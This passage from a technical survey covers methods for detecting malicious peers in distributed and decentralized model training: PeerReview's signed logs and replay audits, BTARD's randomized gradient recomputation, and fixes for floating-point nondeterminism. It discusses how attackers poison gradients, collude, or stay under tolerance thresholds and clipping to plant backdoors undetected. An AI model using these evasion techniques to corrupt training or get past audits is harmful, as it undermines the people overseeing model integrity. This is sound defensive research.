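PeerReview catches this by collecting authenticators. Every peer that receives one from B must forward it to B's witnesses. Each witness periodically takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks B for all the log entries between them. If B has kept a single log, its hash chain contains every other hash that B signed in that range. If B has kept two, the hash it signed for A is on one branch and the hash it signed for C is on the other. No single chain contains both, so any log B returns will contradict one of its signatures.

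The witnesses also collect the authenticators in B's log that came from other peers and send them to those peers' witnesses. Otherwise B could protect a faulty peer it is colluding with by not forwarding that peer's authenticators.

### Replay

If B keeps a single log containing both grants, the log is consistent but its content is wrong. To find such faults, a witness regularly requests all entries since its last audit. It starts a copy of the reference implementation, the software B is supposed to run, from a snapshot of B's state stored in the log. It then feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the logged ones. After granting 8 units to A, the reference implementation would hold C's request for 5, but B's log contains a grant, so B is faulty. This method needs no separate formal description of correct behaviour, because the reference implementation serves as one.

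In a training run, the inputs would be the current model, the batch, any random seeds and the messages from other peers, and the main output would be the update. Replay checks each peer's output using the inputs that peer actually received. This is valuable in a pipeline because an honest stage that received a bad activation would pass its audit, even if a detector had flagged the stage. Its log would also contain the signature of the peer that sent the activation.

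Replay also helps with chips that fail intermittently. If a chip produces one wrong result, that result stays in the peer's signed log, and the peer cannot clear itself by getting the right answer next time. PeerReview exposes this peer like any other faulty peer. If the witness has the bad chip, its accusation fails, because other peers repeat the replay on their own machines before they accept the accusation.

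Haeberlen and colleagues found by accident that PeerReview can detect software bugs. Some bugs in their email system depended on unlucky timing, so they appeared in the original run or in the replay, but not in both. PeerReview reported them as faults and supplied the evidence needed to reproduce them, and the system's developers confirmed several. A witness that runs a different implementation of the same protocol can also detect bugs that behave the same way every time.

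### Silent peers

A peer may also fail to answer. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, describe the resulting dispute as a "he-said-she-said" situation. Peer A claims to have sent a message, and peer B denies having received it. A third peer cannot tell whether A never sent it, B is lying, or the network lost it.

PeerReview gives B another chance to respond without deciding what happened earlier. A sends the message to B's witnesses as a challenge, and they forward it to B. If B is correct, it can accept the message now or resend its earlier acknowledgement. If B does not answer, the witnesses mark it as suspected until it does. The same procedure applies when a peer refuses to hand over part of its log. The challenge then contains two of the peer's own authenticators, which prove that the entries between them exist.

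Correct peers can refuse to deal with a suspected peer until it responds. Haeberlen and colleagues tested this with a video stream that 100 clients, including one freeloader, passed on to each other. When the freeloader forwarded content only if challenged, it still received most of the video on time but had to send more data than an honest client. When it refused to forward anything, the others exposed it and stopped sending it the video. Without PeerReview, the freeloader would have received the whole stream under either strategy without forwarding anything.

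Witnesses keep the evidence they collect, and other peers regularly fetch whatever concerns the peers they deal with. Haeberlen and colleagues list the possible accusations and the conditions for each to be valid:

| Accusation | Evidence | How another peer checks it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peer withholds part of its log | Two authenticators signed by the peer | Requests the entries between them | Suspected until it answers |
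| The peer ignores a message | The message | Sends the peer the message again | Suspected until it acknowledges |
| The peer keeps more than one log | An authenticator and a signed log with a different hash at the same sequence number | Compares the two hashes | Exposed |
| The peer broke the protocol | A signed stretch of log, starting from a snapshot | Replays it | Exposed |

Peers don't have to trust a witness, because each can repeat the check itself. In the last two cases, the accused peer signed the decisive evidence, which Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel call a "signed confession" in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*.

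### Completeness and accuracy

The exact guarantees use two definitions. A peer is detectably faulty if it sends a message that breaks the protocol and affects a correct peer, directly or through a chain of other messages. This includes pairs of messages that no correct peer could have sent in the same run, such as B's two grants. A peer is detectably ignorant if it is not detectably faulty but never acknowledges some message from a correct peer.

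Completeness limits what the protocol can miss:

- Sooner or later, all correct peers suspect every detectably ignorant peer, and they never stop.
- If a peer is detectably faulty because of some message, all correct peers sooner or later expose, or permanently suspect, that peer or one of its faulty accomplices. Accomplices are peers whose own messages followed from the bad one.

Accuracy limits the harm to honest peers:

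- No correct peer suspects another correct peer forever.
- No correct peer ever exposes another correct peer.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove all four statements. Accuracy holds because a correct peer has a single log, so it can answer every valid challenge and never contradicts its own signatures. It also ran the prescribed software on the inputs it recorded, so replaying the log gives the same outputs.

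Completeness includes no deadline for detecting faults, because messages may take any length of time to arrive. Accuracy allows temporary suspicion, so a volunteer with a poor connection might be suspected and cleared many times during a training run.

Both properties concern only what correct peers can observe in messages. PeerReview cannot check whether a peer reports its outside inputs truthfully, which is a serious gap when those inputs are training data. It also enforces the rules only as written, so if a storage network lets users contribute nothing, a freeloader counts as a correct peer.

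### Why an accomplice may take the blame

The second part of completeness does not guarantee that the originator of a fault will be the one exposed. In the toy protocol, suppose C breaks the rules by asking B for more units before releasing the ones it already has. B sees the violation but does not report it because it is C's partner. A has never exchanged messages with C, only with B.

If C's message influenced what B later sent to A, B must account for that when its witnesses audit it. B can show its true log, which contains C's authenticator, and the evidence then reaches C's witnesses. If B leaves C's message out, the replay will not produce what B sent to A, and the witnesses expose B. If B refuses to show the log, it remains under suspicion. B can therefore choose whether B or C gets caught, but at least one of them will be. If C's message had no effect on anything that a correct peer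 received, nobody gets caught, but the message did not harm any correct peer.

An exposed peer has therefore always committed some fault, though perhaps only that of covering for another peer. Correct peers can isolate it and continue, and the colluding group loses another member each time it causes further trouble. Haeberlen and colleagues conclude that a finite number of faulty peers can affect the correct ones only for a finite time. This is enough to clean up a training run, but it is less useful for finding out who first designed an attack, because a colluding group can let its least valuable identity be exposed.

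### The six assumptions

Haeberlen and colleagues list six assumptions:

1. The software that PeerReview checks is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs.
2. A message from one correct peer to another arrives eventually if the sender repeats it often enough.
3. Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or an input that produces a given hash.
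4. Each peer has a signing key tied to a unique identity, and nobody can forge a correct peer's signature.
5. Every peer has a reference implementation of the software that the others should run, and can start it from a snapshot.
6. Among each peer and its witnesses, at least one is correct.

The second, third and fifth are fairly easy to meet when everyone in the training run uses the same released code. The other three need more care, and they fail in different ways.

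If a peer's software is not deterministic, two correct runs can produce different outputs, and a witness may find a mismatch in an honest peer's log and "prove" a fault that never happened. Some sources of randomness are easy to handle because a peer can log the seed of its random-number generator, the time of each event and the order in which parallel tasks finished, and the witness can reuse them. Others require changes to the software. For their file server, Haeberlen and colleagues had to alter 467 lines of the Linux kernel, partly because the file system sometimes used the number of the running process as a random number when deciding where to store data. They also made the server process conflicting requests one at a time. In training, different GPUs can also round the same sum differently, which logging a seed cannot correct.

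Strong identities matter because an exposed peer could otherwise return under a new name. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest certificates that tie each key to one identity, but accept any method that prevents Sybil attacks. Identities also determine who audits whom. In their peer-to-peer systems, a peer's witnesses are the peers whose identifiers are closest to its own, so peers must not be free to choose their identifiers. Otherwise, an attacker could place several of its own identities next to each other and have them audit one another.

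The sixth assumption requires only one correct witness for each faulty peer, not an honest majority among the witnesses or in the whole system. One is enough because it produces evidence that others can check, so nine dishonest witnesses cannot outvote it. A system that runs copies of the same service needs at least 3f + 1 copies to mask f faulty ones. Detecting the faults takes only f + 1 machines, as Haeberlen and colleagues point out. If all of a faulty peer's witnesses are also faulty, the protocol may miss that peer's faults, but it still never exposes an honest peer.

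### How many witnesses each peer needs

The sixth assumption is certain to hold only if each peer has at least as many witnesses as there could be faulty peers. With 100 peers and up to 20% faulty, that means 20 witnesses each. A group that accepts a small risk can use far fewer if it assigns witnesses at random.

Let φ be the share of faulty peers, N the number of peers and w the number of witnesses for each. The chance that all the witnesses of one peer are faulty is about φʷ, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the N peers is 1 − (1 − φʷ)ᴺ. Haeberlen and colleagues require this to be at most some small probability P and solve for w:

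w = ⌈ ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For N = 100 and P = 0.001, the numerator is −11.51. If 20% of the peers are faulty, ln φ is −1.61 and the quotient is 7.2, so each peer needs 8 witnesses. If 45% are faulty, ln φ is −0.80 and the quotient is 14.4, so each needs 15. Even if 60% are faulty, which is too many for any aggregation rule to work, 23 witnesses per peer would be enough.

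The number of witnesses per peer grows only with the logarithm of N. In a group of 1,000 peers, each peer would need 9 witnesses if 20% of the group were faulty and 18 if 45% were. The formula is slightly cautious because it also counts honest peers whose witnesses are all faulty, which causes no harm. Its main weakness is that φ, the faulty share, is a guess about the attacker, and this guess is unreliable where Sybil attacks are possible.

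### What PeerReview costs

Replay adds the most overhead. If peers audit each other and each has w witnesses, every peer repeats the work of w others as well as its own, so its useful throughput falls to about 1/(w + 1) of what it would be without auditing. Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on four file servers with two witnesses each, and throughput fell to roughly one third. If the same ratio held in training, where replay means computing the gradient again, 100 peers would do the useful work of about 11 unaudited peers with 8 witnesses each, and of about 6 with 15 witnesses each.

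When requests came in short bursts, the file servers could recover nearly all the lost speed by postponing audits until quiet periods. Training runs have no such periods because they keep their hardware busy all the time.

The protocol also adds network traffic. Haeberlen and colleagues replayed one day of real use of the email system by 25 people, and average traffic per peer rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second with five witnesses. Most of the increase came from sending logs to witnesses, which grows in proportion to w. Traffic from the check for forked logs grows with w², since every witness of a message's receiver forwards authenticators to every witness of its sender. If w has to grow in proportion to the number of faulty peers, the traffic per peer grows with the square of the size of the system. Assuming 10% of peers were faulty, they estimated that the email system would reach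 its limit at about 130 peers on the home connections of the time.

The fork check is also where accepting a small risk saves most. Of all the copies of an authenticator that witnesses forward, only one has to pass from a correct witness to a correct witness. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore let each witness forward a copy only with probability

ξ = (1 − Pₘ^(1/w²)) / (1 − φ)²

where Pₘ is the acceptable chance of missing one particular fault. With 8 witnesses, 20% faulty peers and Pₘ = 0.001, ξ is 0.16, so the witnesses send about 10 copies instead of 64. As w grows, the number of copies levels off at about 11. With random witness sets as well, the traffic per peer grows only with the logarithm of the number of peers. By extrapolation from the measured traffic, the email system would then work with more than 10,000 peers, while a miss would remain a one-in-a-million event.

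Signatures add a fixed delay. An empty request to the file server took 0.08 milliseconds without PeerReview and 1.6 milliseconds with it. Creating and checking signatures accounted for nearly all of the increase. This delay is large for a local file server but would hardly be noticeable in a training step that takes seconds.

Logs for the email system took up a modest 14.4 megabytes per peer per hour, or less than 125 gigabytes a year. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months before deleting old entries. Evidence against an exposed peer remains valid after the deletion because it is self-contained, but a peer that was only suspected may be trusted again once the relevant entries are gone.

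These figures for traffic and storage do not transfer to training, because model updates are much larger than emails. An update with a billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes. PeerReview saves some bandwidth by sending witnesses only the hashes of a peer's outputs, because the replay regenerates the outputs themselves. It can also send a hash in place of any part of a message that the software never examines. But a peer that averages updates uses every number in them, so its witnesses need its inputs in full.

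### Successors built for one protocol

PeerReview has high overhead partly because it does not use the meaning of the messages. Several later systems have less overhead because each is designed for a single protocol.

*CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds accountability to Raft, a widely used protocol that keeps identical copies of a log on several servers. Raft tolerates servers that crash, but a single server that violates the protocol can make the copies differ. The paper proves that every such failure involves one of a few kinds of violation. A leader may send different entries for the same position to different servers, or a server may vote improperly, for example for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Leaders therefore need only sign their entries, and the other servers their votes and confirmations. If servers violate the protocol and the copies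 differ, an auditor who compares the servers' records can always identify at least one server responsible, even if all but two are violating the protocol.

In accountable Raft, each message that copies entries to another server grows by 162 bytes, compared with 388 bytes under PeerReview. The comparison is theoretical, and it favors PeerReview because it omits the traffic between witnesses. In tests with four servers and small messages, accountable Raft reached 87.8% of normal Raft's peak throughput, with 46% more delay. The savings depend on having a separate auditor that honest servers allow to inspect their records, whereas in PeerReview the peers do the auditing themselves.

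*IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021) does the same for ledgers that several organisations run together. The servers process transactions in batches and sign each batch once. They sign the root of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value commits the signer to every entry below it. Clients receive receipts signed by more than two thirds of the servers. If two receipts contradict each other, some servers must have signed both. With four servers, for example, each receipt has three signatures, so any two receipts share at least two signers. Anyone can replay the ledger against the receipts and prove that at least a third of the servers misbehaved, even if every server is faulty.

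IA-CCF processed 47,841 transactions per second. A version that used PeerReview's method was about ten times slower because it had to sign every message. IA-CCF relies on an outside enforcer, such as a court, that can force members to hand over the ledger. IA-CCF does not blame servers that fail to issue receipts, whereas PeerReview would at least suspect them. Researchers are still studying silent nodes, and *Vigil* (2026) deals with those that are selectively silent.

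Another approach is to make equivocation impossible. Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) built *TNIC*, a network card that numbers and authenticates each outgoing message in hardware. Even an attacker who controls the rest of the computer cannot get the card to authenticate two different messages under the same number. They rebuilt PeerReview and other systems on top of it. With such cards, witnesses should have much less need to compare authenticators, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer, which is a lot to ask of volunteers who bring their own machines.

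Accountable Raft and IA-CCF mainly reduce signatures, messages and storage. In training, the main overhead would be replay, and their methods do little to speed it up. In IA-CCF's tests with four servers, an audit was only 23% faster than the original execution. IA-CCF does replay less often, however, because an audit starts only when somebody has contradictory receipts. PeerReview's witnesses can also wait to audit until the service gets worse, though they may miss faults in the meantime. Waiting for visible problems would be risky in training, where a backdoor leaves the loss almost unchanged. Checking a random sample of the gradients avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on a complaint.

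## Auditing gradients during training: the BTARD protocol

Gorbunov and colleagues built such random checks into the training procedure. Their protocol, BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), is meant for data-parallel runs on public data with no server or peer that everyone trusts. It extends butterfly all-reduce, where each peer combines one slice of everybody's gradient. In BTARD, all peers commit to their gradients before a random draw picks a few peers to recompute the gradients of others. If a gradient turns out to be wrong, the group bans its sender.

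A BTARD validator has to fetch far less than a PeerReview witness. The data are public and every peer already holds the model, so the validator can recompute the gradient and compare hashes.

### Committing to a gradient

At each step, every peer has a seed that determines which training examples go into its batch. The seed is the hash of the peer's number and a random value that the group drew in the previous step. Anyone can therefore work out another peer's batch, and no peer can choose its own. The peer computes its gradient on these examples and cuts it into n slices. Before sending any slices, it broadcasts a signed hash of each one. If a peer broadcasts two different hashes for the same slice, the others ban it for equivocation.

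Peer j then collects slice j from every peer, checks each one against its hash, and combines them by centered clipping, which limits how far any one slice can shift the result. It broadcasts a hash of the combined slice and sends the slice to the other peers. Each peer assembles the full update from the n combined slices.

The group draws the peers whose work it will check only after every peer has committed to both the gradient it computed and the slice it combined. If attackers knew in advance which steps would go unchecked, they would attack only in those.

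### A draw that nobody controls

The peers draw the random number among themselves, with a method that goes back to a 1983 paper by Blum on flipping a coin by telephone:

1. Each peer picks a random string and broadcasts a hash of it, computed together with the peer's identity and a second, long random string.
2. Once all the hashes have arrived, the peers reveal their strings and check each other's against the hashes.
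3. They combine the strings bit by bit. A bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of strings have a 1 in that place.

A single honest string is enough to make the result random, because the attackers had to commit to theirs before seeing it. Including the peer's identity in the hash prevents others from copying the commitment, and the string's length prevents them from finding the string by trying every possibility.

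The last peer to reveal its string can work out the result early and refuse to continue if the result is unfavorable. The group then bans that peer and repeats the draw. Attackers can force a new draw this way, but they lose a member each time, which is about what they would lose if that member were caught.

The number sets the batches for the next step. It also picks m validators and, for each of them, one peer to check.

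### Recomputation and accusation

A validator skips its own gradient in the next step and uses the time to recompute its target's gradient from the step just finished. It then compares the hashes of the result with those the target broadcast, so no gradients need to be sent over the network. When 2 of 16 peers are validators, checking uses an eighth of the group's computing power, compared with eight ninths under PeerReview with eight witnesses per peer.

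If the hashes differ, the validator broadcasts an accusation, and all the other peers recompute the gradient. They ban the accused peer if the accusation is correct and the accuser if it is not. They don't need to vote because they all use the same broadcast messages and should get the same result. Each false accusation makes the other peers recompute one gradient but also gets an attacker banned, so attackers can slow training this way only a limited number of times.

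A malicious validator can also approve a fellow attacker without computing anything. BTARD has no penalty for this, but attackers cannot arrange it because the draw decides who checks whom. A more lasting weakness is that validators check only the step just finished, so if a bad gradient escapes that draw, nobody checks it later.

### Checking an aggregator with a single number

A dishonest peer may compute its own gradient correctly and then return a wrong result for the slice it combines. To check that result directly, the other peers would need every peer's version of the slice. With n peers and a model with d parameters, checking every slice this way would require each peer to handle about nd numbers per step instead of d, which would eliminate the communication savings of all-reduce.

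BTARD uses a property of centered clipping instead. The aggregator repeats the clipping step, starting each time from its last result, until the result x stops moving. At that point the clipped differences cancel out:

Σ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

The five peers in the example sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100, with τ = 0.5. One clipping step from 1.0 gave 0.9, and repeating the step converges to 0.875. Subtracting 0.875 from each peer's value gives differences of 0.125, 0.225, 0.025, 0.125 and, after clipping, −0.5, which add up to zero. If the aggregator returned 0.5 instead, the clipped differences would add up to 1.4.

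A real slice can contain millions of numbers, so each peer condenses its clipped difference into one. The group's random number gives all peers the same random direction z, and peer i broadcasts the inner product

sᵢ = ⟨z, (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖)⟩

If x is correct, the n values of sᵢ add up to zero for any z. If x is wrong, the clipped differences add up to some non-zero vector, and the values of sᵢ add up to zero only if z is exactly perpendicular to that vector, which has probability zero for a random direction. The aggregator committed to x before z existed, so it could not choose a wrong x that would pass the test. The proof assumes that honest peers solve the equation exactly. In the experiments with the image classifier, the peers stopped at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so a very small error could pass.

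Accomplices can still cover for the aggregator by broadcasting false values that bring the sum back to zero. An honest aggregator would notice the false values, because it holds every peer's version of its slice, but a dishonest one won't report them. Validators therefore recompute their target's sᵢ as well as its gradient. If a value is false, the group bans both the target and the aggregator that should have reported it.

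Another check limits the damage in the meantime. If more than half the peers report that a combined slice is more than a set distance from their own version, the whole group repeats the aggregation. This uses a lot of resources, but an honest group should seldom need it. Under the paper's assumptions about gradient noise, 200 honest peers would trigger it by chance at most about once every 66 steps.

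### Removing a peer at the price of leaving

If A does not send B its slice, B cannot prove this to the others. PeerReview would settle the dispute with a challenge through witnesses, but BTARD lets B remove A without evidence if B leaves too.

As long as honest peers never use this rule against each other, each use removes at least one attacker and at most one honest peer. A dishonest minority can therefore only shrink its own share, for instance from 7 of 16 (43.8%) to 6 of 14 (42.9%). But if all seven attackers used the rule against honest peers, only two peers would remain, both honest. The model would be safe, but the run would have lost seven eighths of its computing power.

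This rule gives up what PeerReview calls accuracy, since an honest peer can be removed and no evidence could clear it. Slow connections add to the risk because a peer that misses a deadline looks like one that refuses to send. Two honest peers may then remove each other, which raises the attackers' share of the remaining peers.

### The chance of catching a cheat

In a group of n peers with b attackers and m validators, the draw selects any given peer for checking with probability m/n. The validator is honest with a probability of about (n − b)/n. The chance that an honest validator checks a particular attacker in a given step is therefore

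q ≈ (m/n) · (n − b)/n

An attacker who cheats on k steps has to escape every time, which happens with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For 16 peers, 2 validators and 7 attackers, q is 2/16 × 9/16, or about 0.07.

| Steps on which the peer cheats | Chance that the group catches it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 50 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

A single bad step usually goes undetected, but an attacker who keeps cheating is caught after about 14 steps on average. The risk to the group is higher when all seven attackers cheat in the same step, because honest validators then catch at least one of them 46% of the time.

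The formula ignores the fact that a validator never checks itself. The true chance of an honest validator is therefore 9/15, and q is 0.075. It also ignores bans, which change n and b during the run, and each banned attacker makes the group more likely to catch the rest. Its larger simplification is to assume that recomputation always reveals a bad gradient and never flags a good one.

*SciCheck* (2026) compared the same kind of formula with measurements. In its setup, a single scientist trains a model, and a verifier re-runs k randomly chosen segments to check whether the scientist computed them. A run in which a share s is forged should pass with a probability of at most (1 − s)ᵏ. For ten segments and forged shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the limits are 35%, 3% and 0.1%, and the measured pass rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and 0%. The highest rate came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45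 forged runs passed. In 21 of these, none of the ten draws had landed on a forged segment, so they passed by chance and not because the replay missed a forgery.

The frequency of checks can vary during training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the chance of detecting a cheating peer as 1 − Π(1 − pₜ), where pₜ is the probability of a check at step t and the product is over the steps on which the peer cheats. A BTARD group could use more validators in the phases when an attacker would gain most, and fewer at other times, with the same total computation.

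### Why the total harm is limited

Gorbunov and colleagues proved that clipping and audits together limit the total harm. To reach a model whose expected squared gradient is at most ε², BTARD needs a number of steps of the order of

LΔ/ε² + LΔσ²/(nε⁴) + nδσ²/(mε²)

where Δ is the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, L measures how quickly the gradient can change, σ² is the noise in honest gradients and δ is the share of attackers. Only the last term comes from the attackers. Halving ε multiplies it by 4 but multiplies the middle term, which is due to ordinary noise, by 16. For a demanding enough target, the attackers therefore add almost nothing to the length of the run. Centered clipping with momentum but without bans has an attack term of δσ²/ε⁴, which grows as fast as the noise term and never becomes negligible.

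The theorem applies only when at most about 10% of peers are attackers. It also assumes that honest peers know how many attackers are active at each step, which Gorbunov and colleagues call unrealistic. Without that knowledge, the last term is n times larger, and the version they analyse takes a plain average without clipping, relying on the audits and the distance check. Their experiments used fixed clipping and a much higher share of attackers, so the proofs do not directly explain the results.

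### The experiments of 2022

In the main test, 16 peers trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the group banned them. Attackers drawn as validators accused nobody. The attacks included reversed gradients and random vectors (both enlarged a thousandfold), wrong labels, gradients from 1,000 steps earlier, and the two attacks designed to stay within or near the spread of honest gradients.

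All seven attackers were usually banned within 150 steps, which agrees with the formula. With one validator, an attacker who cheats constantly has a 0.5% chance of lasting 150 steps, so all seven should be gone by then in about 97% of runs. With strong clipping, which shortened almost half of the vectors, one validator was enough for the model to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the original centered clipping failed against most of the attacks, even though each had a trusted server.

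Attackers who attacked only at every tenth step stayed in the group longer but had less effect, and one validator was again enough. One validator was also enough when there were three attackers instead of seven. When nobody attacked, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6%, from a baseline of 93.5%.

Gorbunov and colleagues trained the language model ALBERT-large on 16 cloud machines, seven of them malicious, with one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have taken to reach the pre-attack loss from scratch. They did not test the two subtle attacks, including the one that was hardest to stop on images, because the attackers would have needed an additional all-reduce at every step to coordinate them.

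A larger experiment used 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, and four validators. The group banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps and returned to the normal learning curve after about 150. The researchers had the resources for only one run for each of two attacks. The experiment trained a small language model, and its scale is modest by the standards of 2026, when open runs train models with billions of parameters.

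The computing overhead was low. A training step with ALBERT-large took 28.6 seconds on average, mostly for communication. Clipping on an ordinary processor took less than 3% of that time, or less than 4% during an attack. Validators also don't contribute gradients of their own, so having one validator among 16 peers takes up another sixteenth of the computing power.

BTARD requires each peer to communicate O(d + n²) data per step. The d term comes from exchanging gradient slices, as in ordinary all-reduce. The n² term arises because each of the n peers broadcasts about n hashes and n projection values, which every peer has to receive and pass on. With 100 peers, 10,000 hashes of 32 bytes take up 0.3 megabytes, a small fraction of a 2-gigabyte update. With 10,000 peers, the hashes alone would take up 3.2 gigabytes, more than the update.

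### Where the design applies

BTARD requires public data and peers that each hold the whole model, which rules out both federated learning and pipelines.

Both the clipping and the removal rule require attackers to be a minority. Accusations work even without an honest majority, because each honest peer recomputes the gradient and decides for itself. The proofs also assume a fixed set of attackers. For open groups, Gorbunov and colleagues add a trial period in which newcomers must compute honestly before their gradients count.

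*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later showed that an attacker who knows the reference point of centered clipping can build its update around that point and escape the clipping. BTARD is probably less vulnerable than the original method, because it repeats the clipping until the starting point has little effect on the result. An attacker who sent such an update would also fail an audit.

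### Later ways to check or avoid untrusted aggregators

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes a system that audits peers in a pipeline. A validator follows a randomly chosen peer and repeats part of its work without the peer knowing when. Instead of BTARD's projection test, IOTA has two peers average each slice of the weights. Every possible pair of peers on a layer shares one slice, so a peer that cheats disagrees with nearly all the others. In an illustration with 50 peers, the 10 dishonest ones stood out clearly.

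Two colluding peers could still agree on a wrong average for the slice they share. With 10 colluders among 50 peers, that could affect 45 of the 1,225 slices, or 3.7%. Quinque and colleagues make collusion harder by telling each peer only about its own slices. However, everyone has to trust the central orchestrator that hands out the work.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) relied more on trust. Its open run trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days with 330 contributor nodes. Only the operator's own machines averaged the weights, mainly so that an unreliable volunteer could not disrupt a round. This also prevents volunteers from cheating when weights are averaged, with little overhead. The operator checked that newcomers ran unmodified software before admitting them, but a check on entry cannot detect a chip that later starts to miscalculate.

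*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also combines random projections with occasional replay, but to certify a run by a single trainer instead of a group. The projections serve as fingerprints of the weights at each update, so a dishonest trainer cannot avoid detection by altering just a few weights. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with the certificate as without it.

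### Honest peers with different hardware

BTARD compares hashes of gradients, and changing a single bit of a gradient changes its hash completely. The ALBERT experiments used identical GPUs, which volunteers would not have. *ReplayAudit* (2026) compared the same matrix multiplications on a GPU and a CPU and found mismatches in 0.042% to 0.195% of the results. *OVIG* (2026) accepts that such differences will occasionally make an audit reject honest work, and aims to keep that error rate low. In BTARD, the same differences could get an honest peer permanently banned. Peers with different hardware could also reach different verdicts on the same accusation, which would split the group.

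A validator with a faulty chip runs a similar risk, because the protocol removes validators that make mistaken accusations. A validator should therefore repeat the calculation before accusing a peer, preferably on another machine.

IOTA's validators measure cosine similarity instead of comparing hashes. Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the check tolerates rounding differences, but an attacker can hide a deliberate change of the same size.

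## Proving that a disputed computation was wrong

### Why two honest machines disagree

Computers store most of a neural network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, and the processor rounds every result to the nearest of them. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

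(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −99,999,999. The processor rounds it to −10⁸, so the 1 is lost before the large numbers cancel.

Training consists largely of long sums. Every entry of a matrix product may add up thousands of terms, and a GPU splits that work among many threads. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPUs with different numbers of cores or amounts of memory tend to split it differently. Even on one device, the order of addition can change with how the data are laid out in memory. As a result, machines that work correctly and follow the same standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, can produce gradients that differ only in the last digits, which is enough to make BTARD's comparison of hashes fail.

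### Fixing the order of additions

RepOps, a library by Arun and colleagues, makes different GPUs add in the same order. An entry of the product of two matrices A and B is

Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₖBₖⱼ

The threads can work on different entries in any order, because no entry affects another. Within an entry, RepOps always adds the terms from left to right. It also has its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh, because the standard versions can also give different results on different devices.

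A fixed order leaves some of the GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small. Multiplying 256-by-256 matrices took about 200% longer than with the manufacturer's software. For large matrices, the extra time levelled off at about 35% on a T4, an older card, and at 60–70% on an RTX 3090, a gaming card.

With RepOps, training the language model Llama-1B took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, but 374% longer on the older T4. The overhead can thus be heaviest on older cards, which are common in the mixed groups that need RepOps most. The much smaller DistilBERT took 312% longer on the A100, partly because Arun and colleagues had not optimised some of the operations it uses. These figures slightly understate the overhead, because the baseline is ordinary 32-bit training, while most large models train in faster 16-bit formats.

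The 2025 version of RepOps handled one GPU per participant and only 32-bit numbers, because GPUs follow the standard less consistently in 16-bit formats. Neither restriction is still necessary on identical hardware. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report bit-for-bit repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, with training taking 1.6% to 8.2% longer. They used deterministic versions of existing software, including an attention routine that runs only in 16-bit formats. Splitting single layers across GPUs remains difficult because the deterministic settings for it reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The eight GPUs were also the same type, so the result does not help a volunteer with a gaming card reproduce an H100's work.

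### Logging the rounding

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that lets each machine add in its own order but has them all round the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, a peer computes each operation in 64-bit arithmetic and then rounds the result to 32 bits. The 64-bit results still differ between machines, but only in digits that the rounding usually removes.

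The exception is a value close to the midpoint between two adjacent 32-bit numbers. Suppose one machine gets 100,000,003.9999999 and another gets 100,000,004.0000001. The first rounds down to 100,000,000 and the second rounds up to 100,000,008, so a difference of 0.0000002 becomes a difference of 8. To prevent this, the peer logs which way it rounded in such cases, and an auditor repeating the computation rounds the same way. The auditor should follow the log only where its own value is also near a midpoint. Otherwise a dishonest peer could use the log to shift any result to an adjacent 32-bit number.

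Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, a smaller slowdown than RepOps caused for Llama-1B. However, the log for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took up 18 MB per step, or 180 GB over 10,000 steps. Arun and colleagues also object that the disagreements are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. And a peer that must compute in a wider format loses much of the benefit of low-precision training.

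### Accepting small differences

A checker can instead accept any result close enough to its own, as IOTA's validators do. The difficulty is choosing a tolerance. When a machine adds n numbers x₁, …, xₙ in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is, whatever the order, at most about

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

In practice, many rounding errors cancel and the typical error grows roughly with √n, so for a sum of 4,096 terms the worst case is about 64 times the typical error. A group that uses the worst-case bound will never convict an honest peer because of rounding, but an attacker can introduce errors about 64 times as large as the typical honest error without being convicted. A tighter, statistical threshold limits the attacker to smaller errors but will occasionally convict an honest peer. The worst-case bound is even less useful across a whole network, because the possible errors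 build up from layer to layer.

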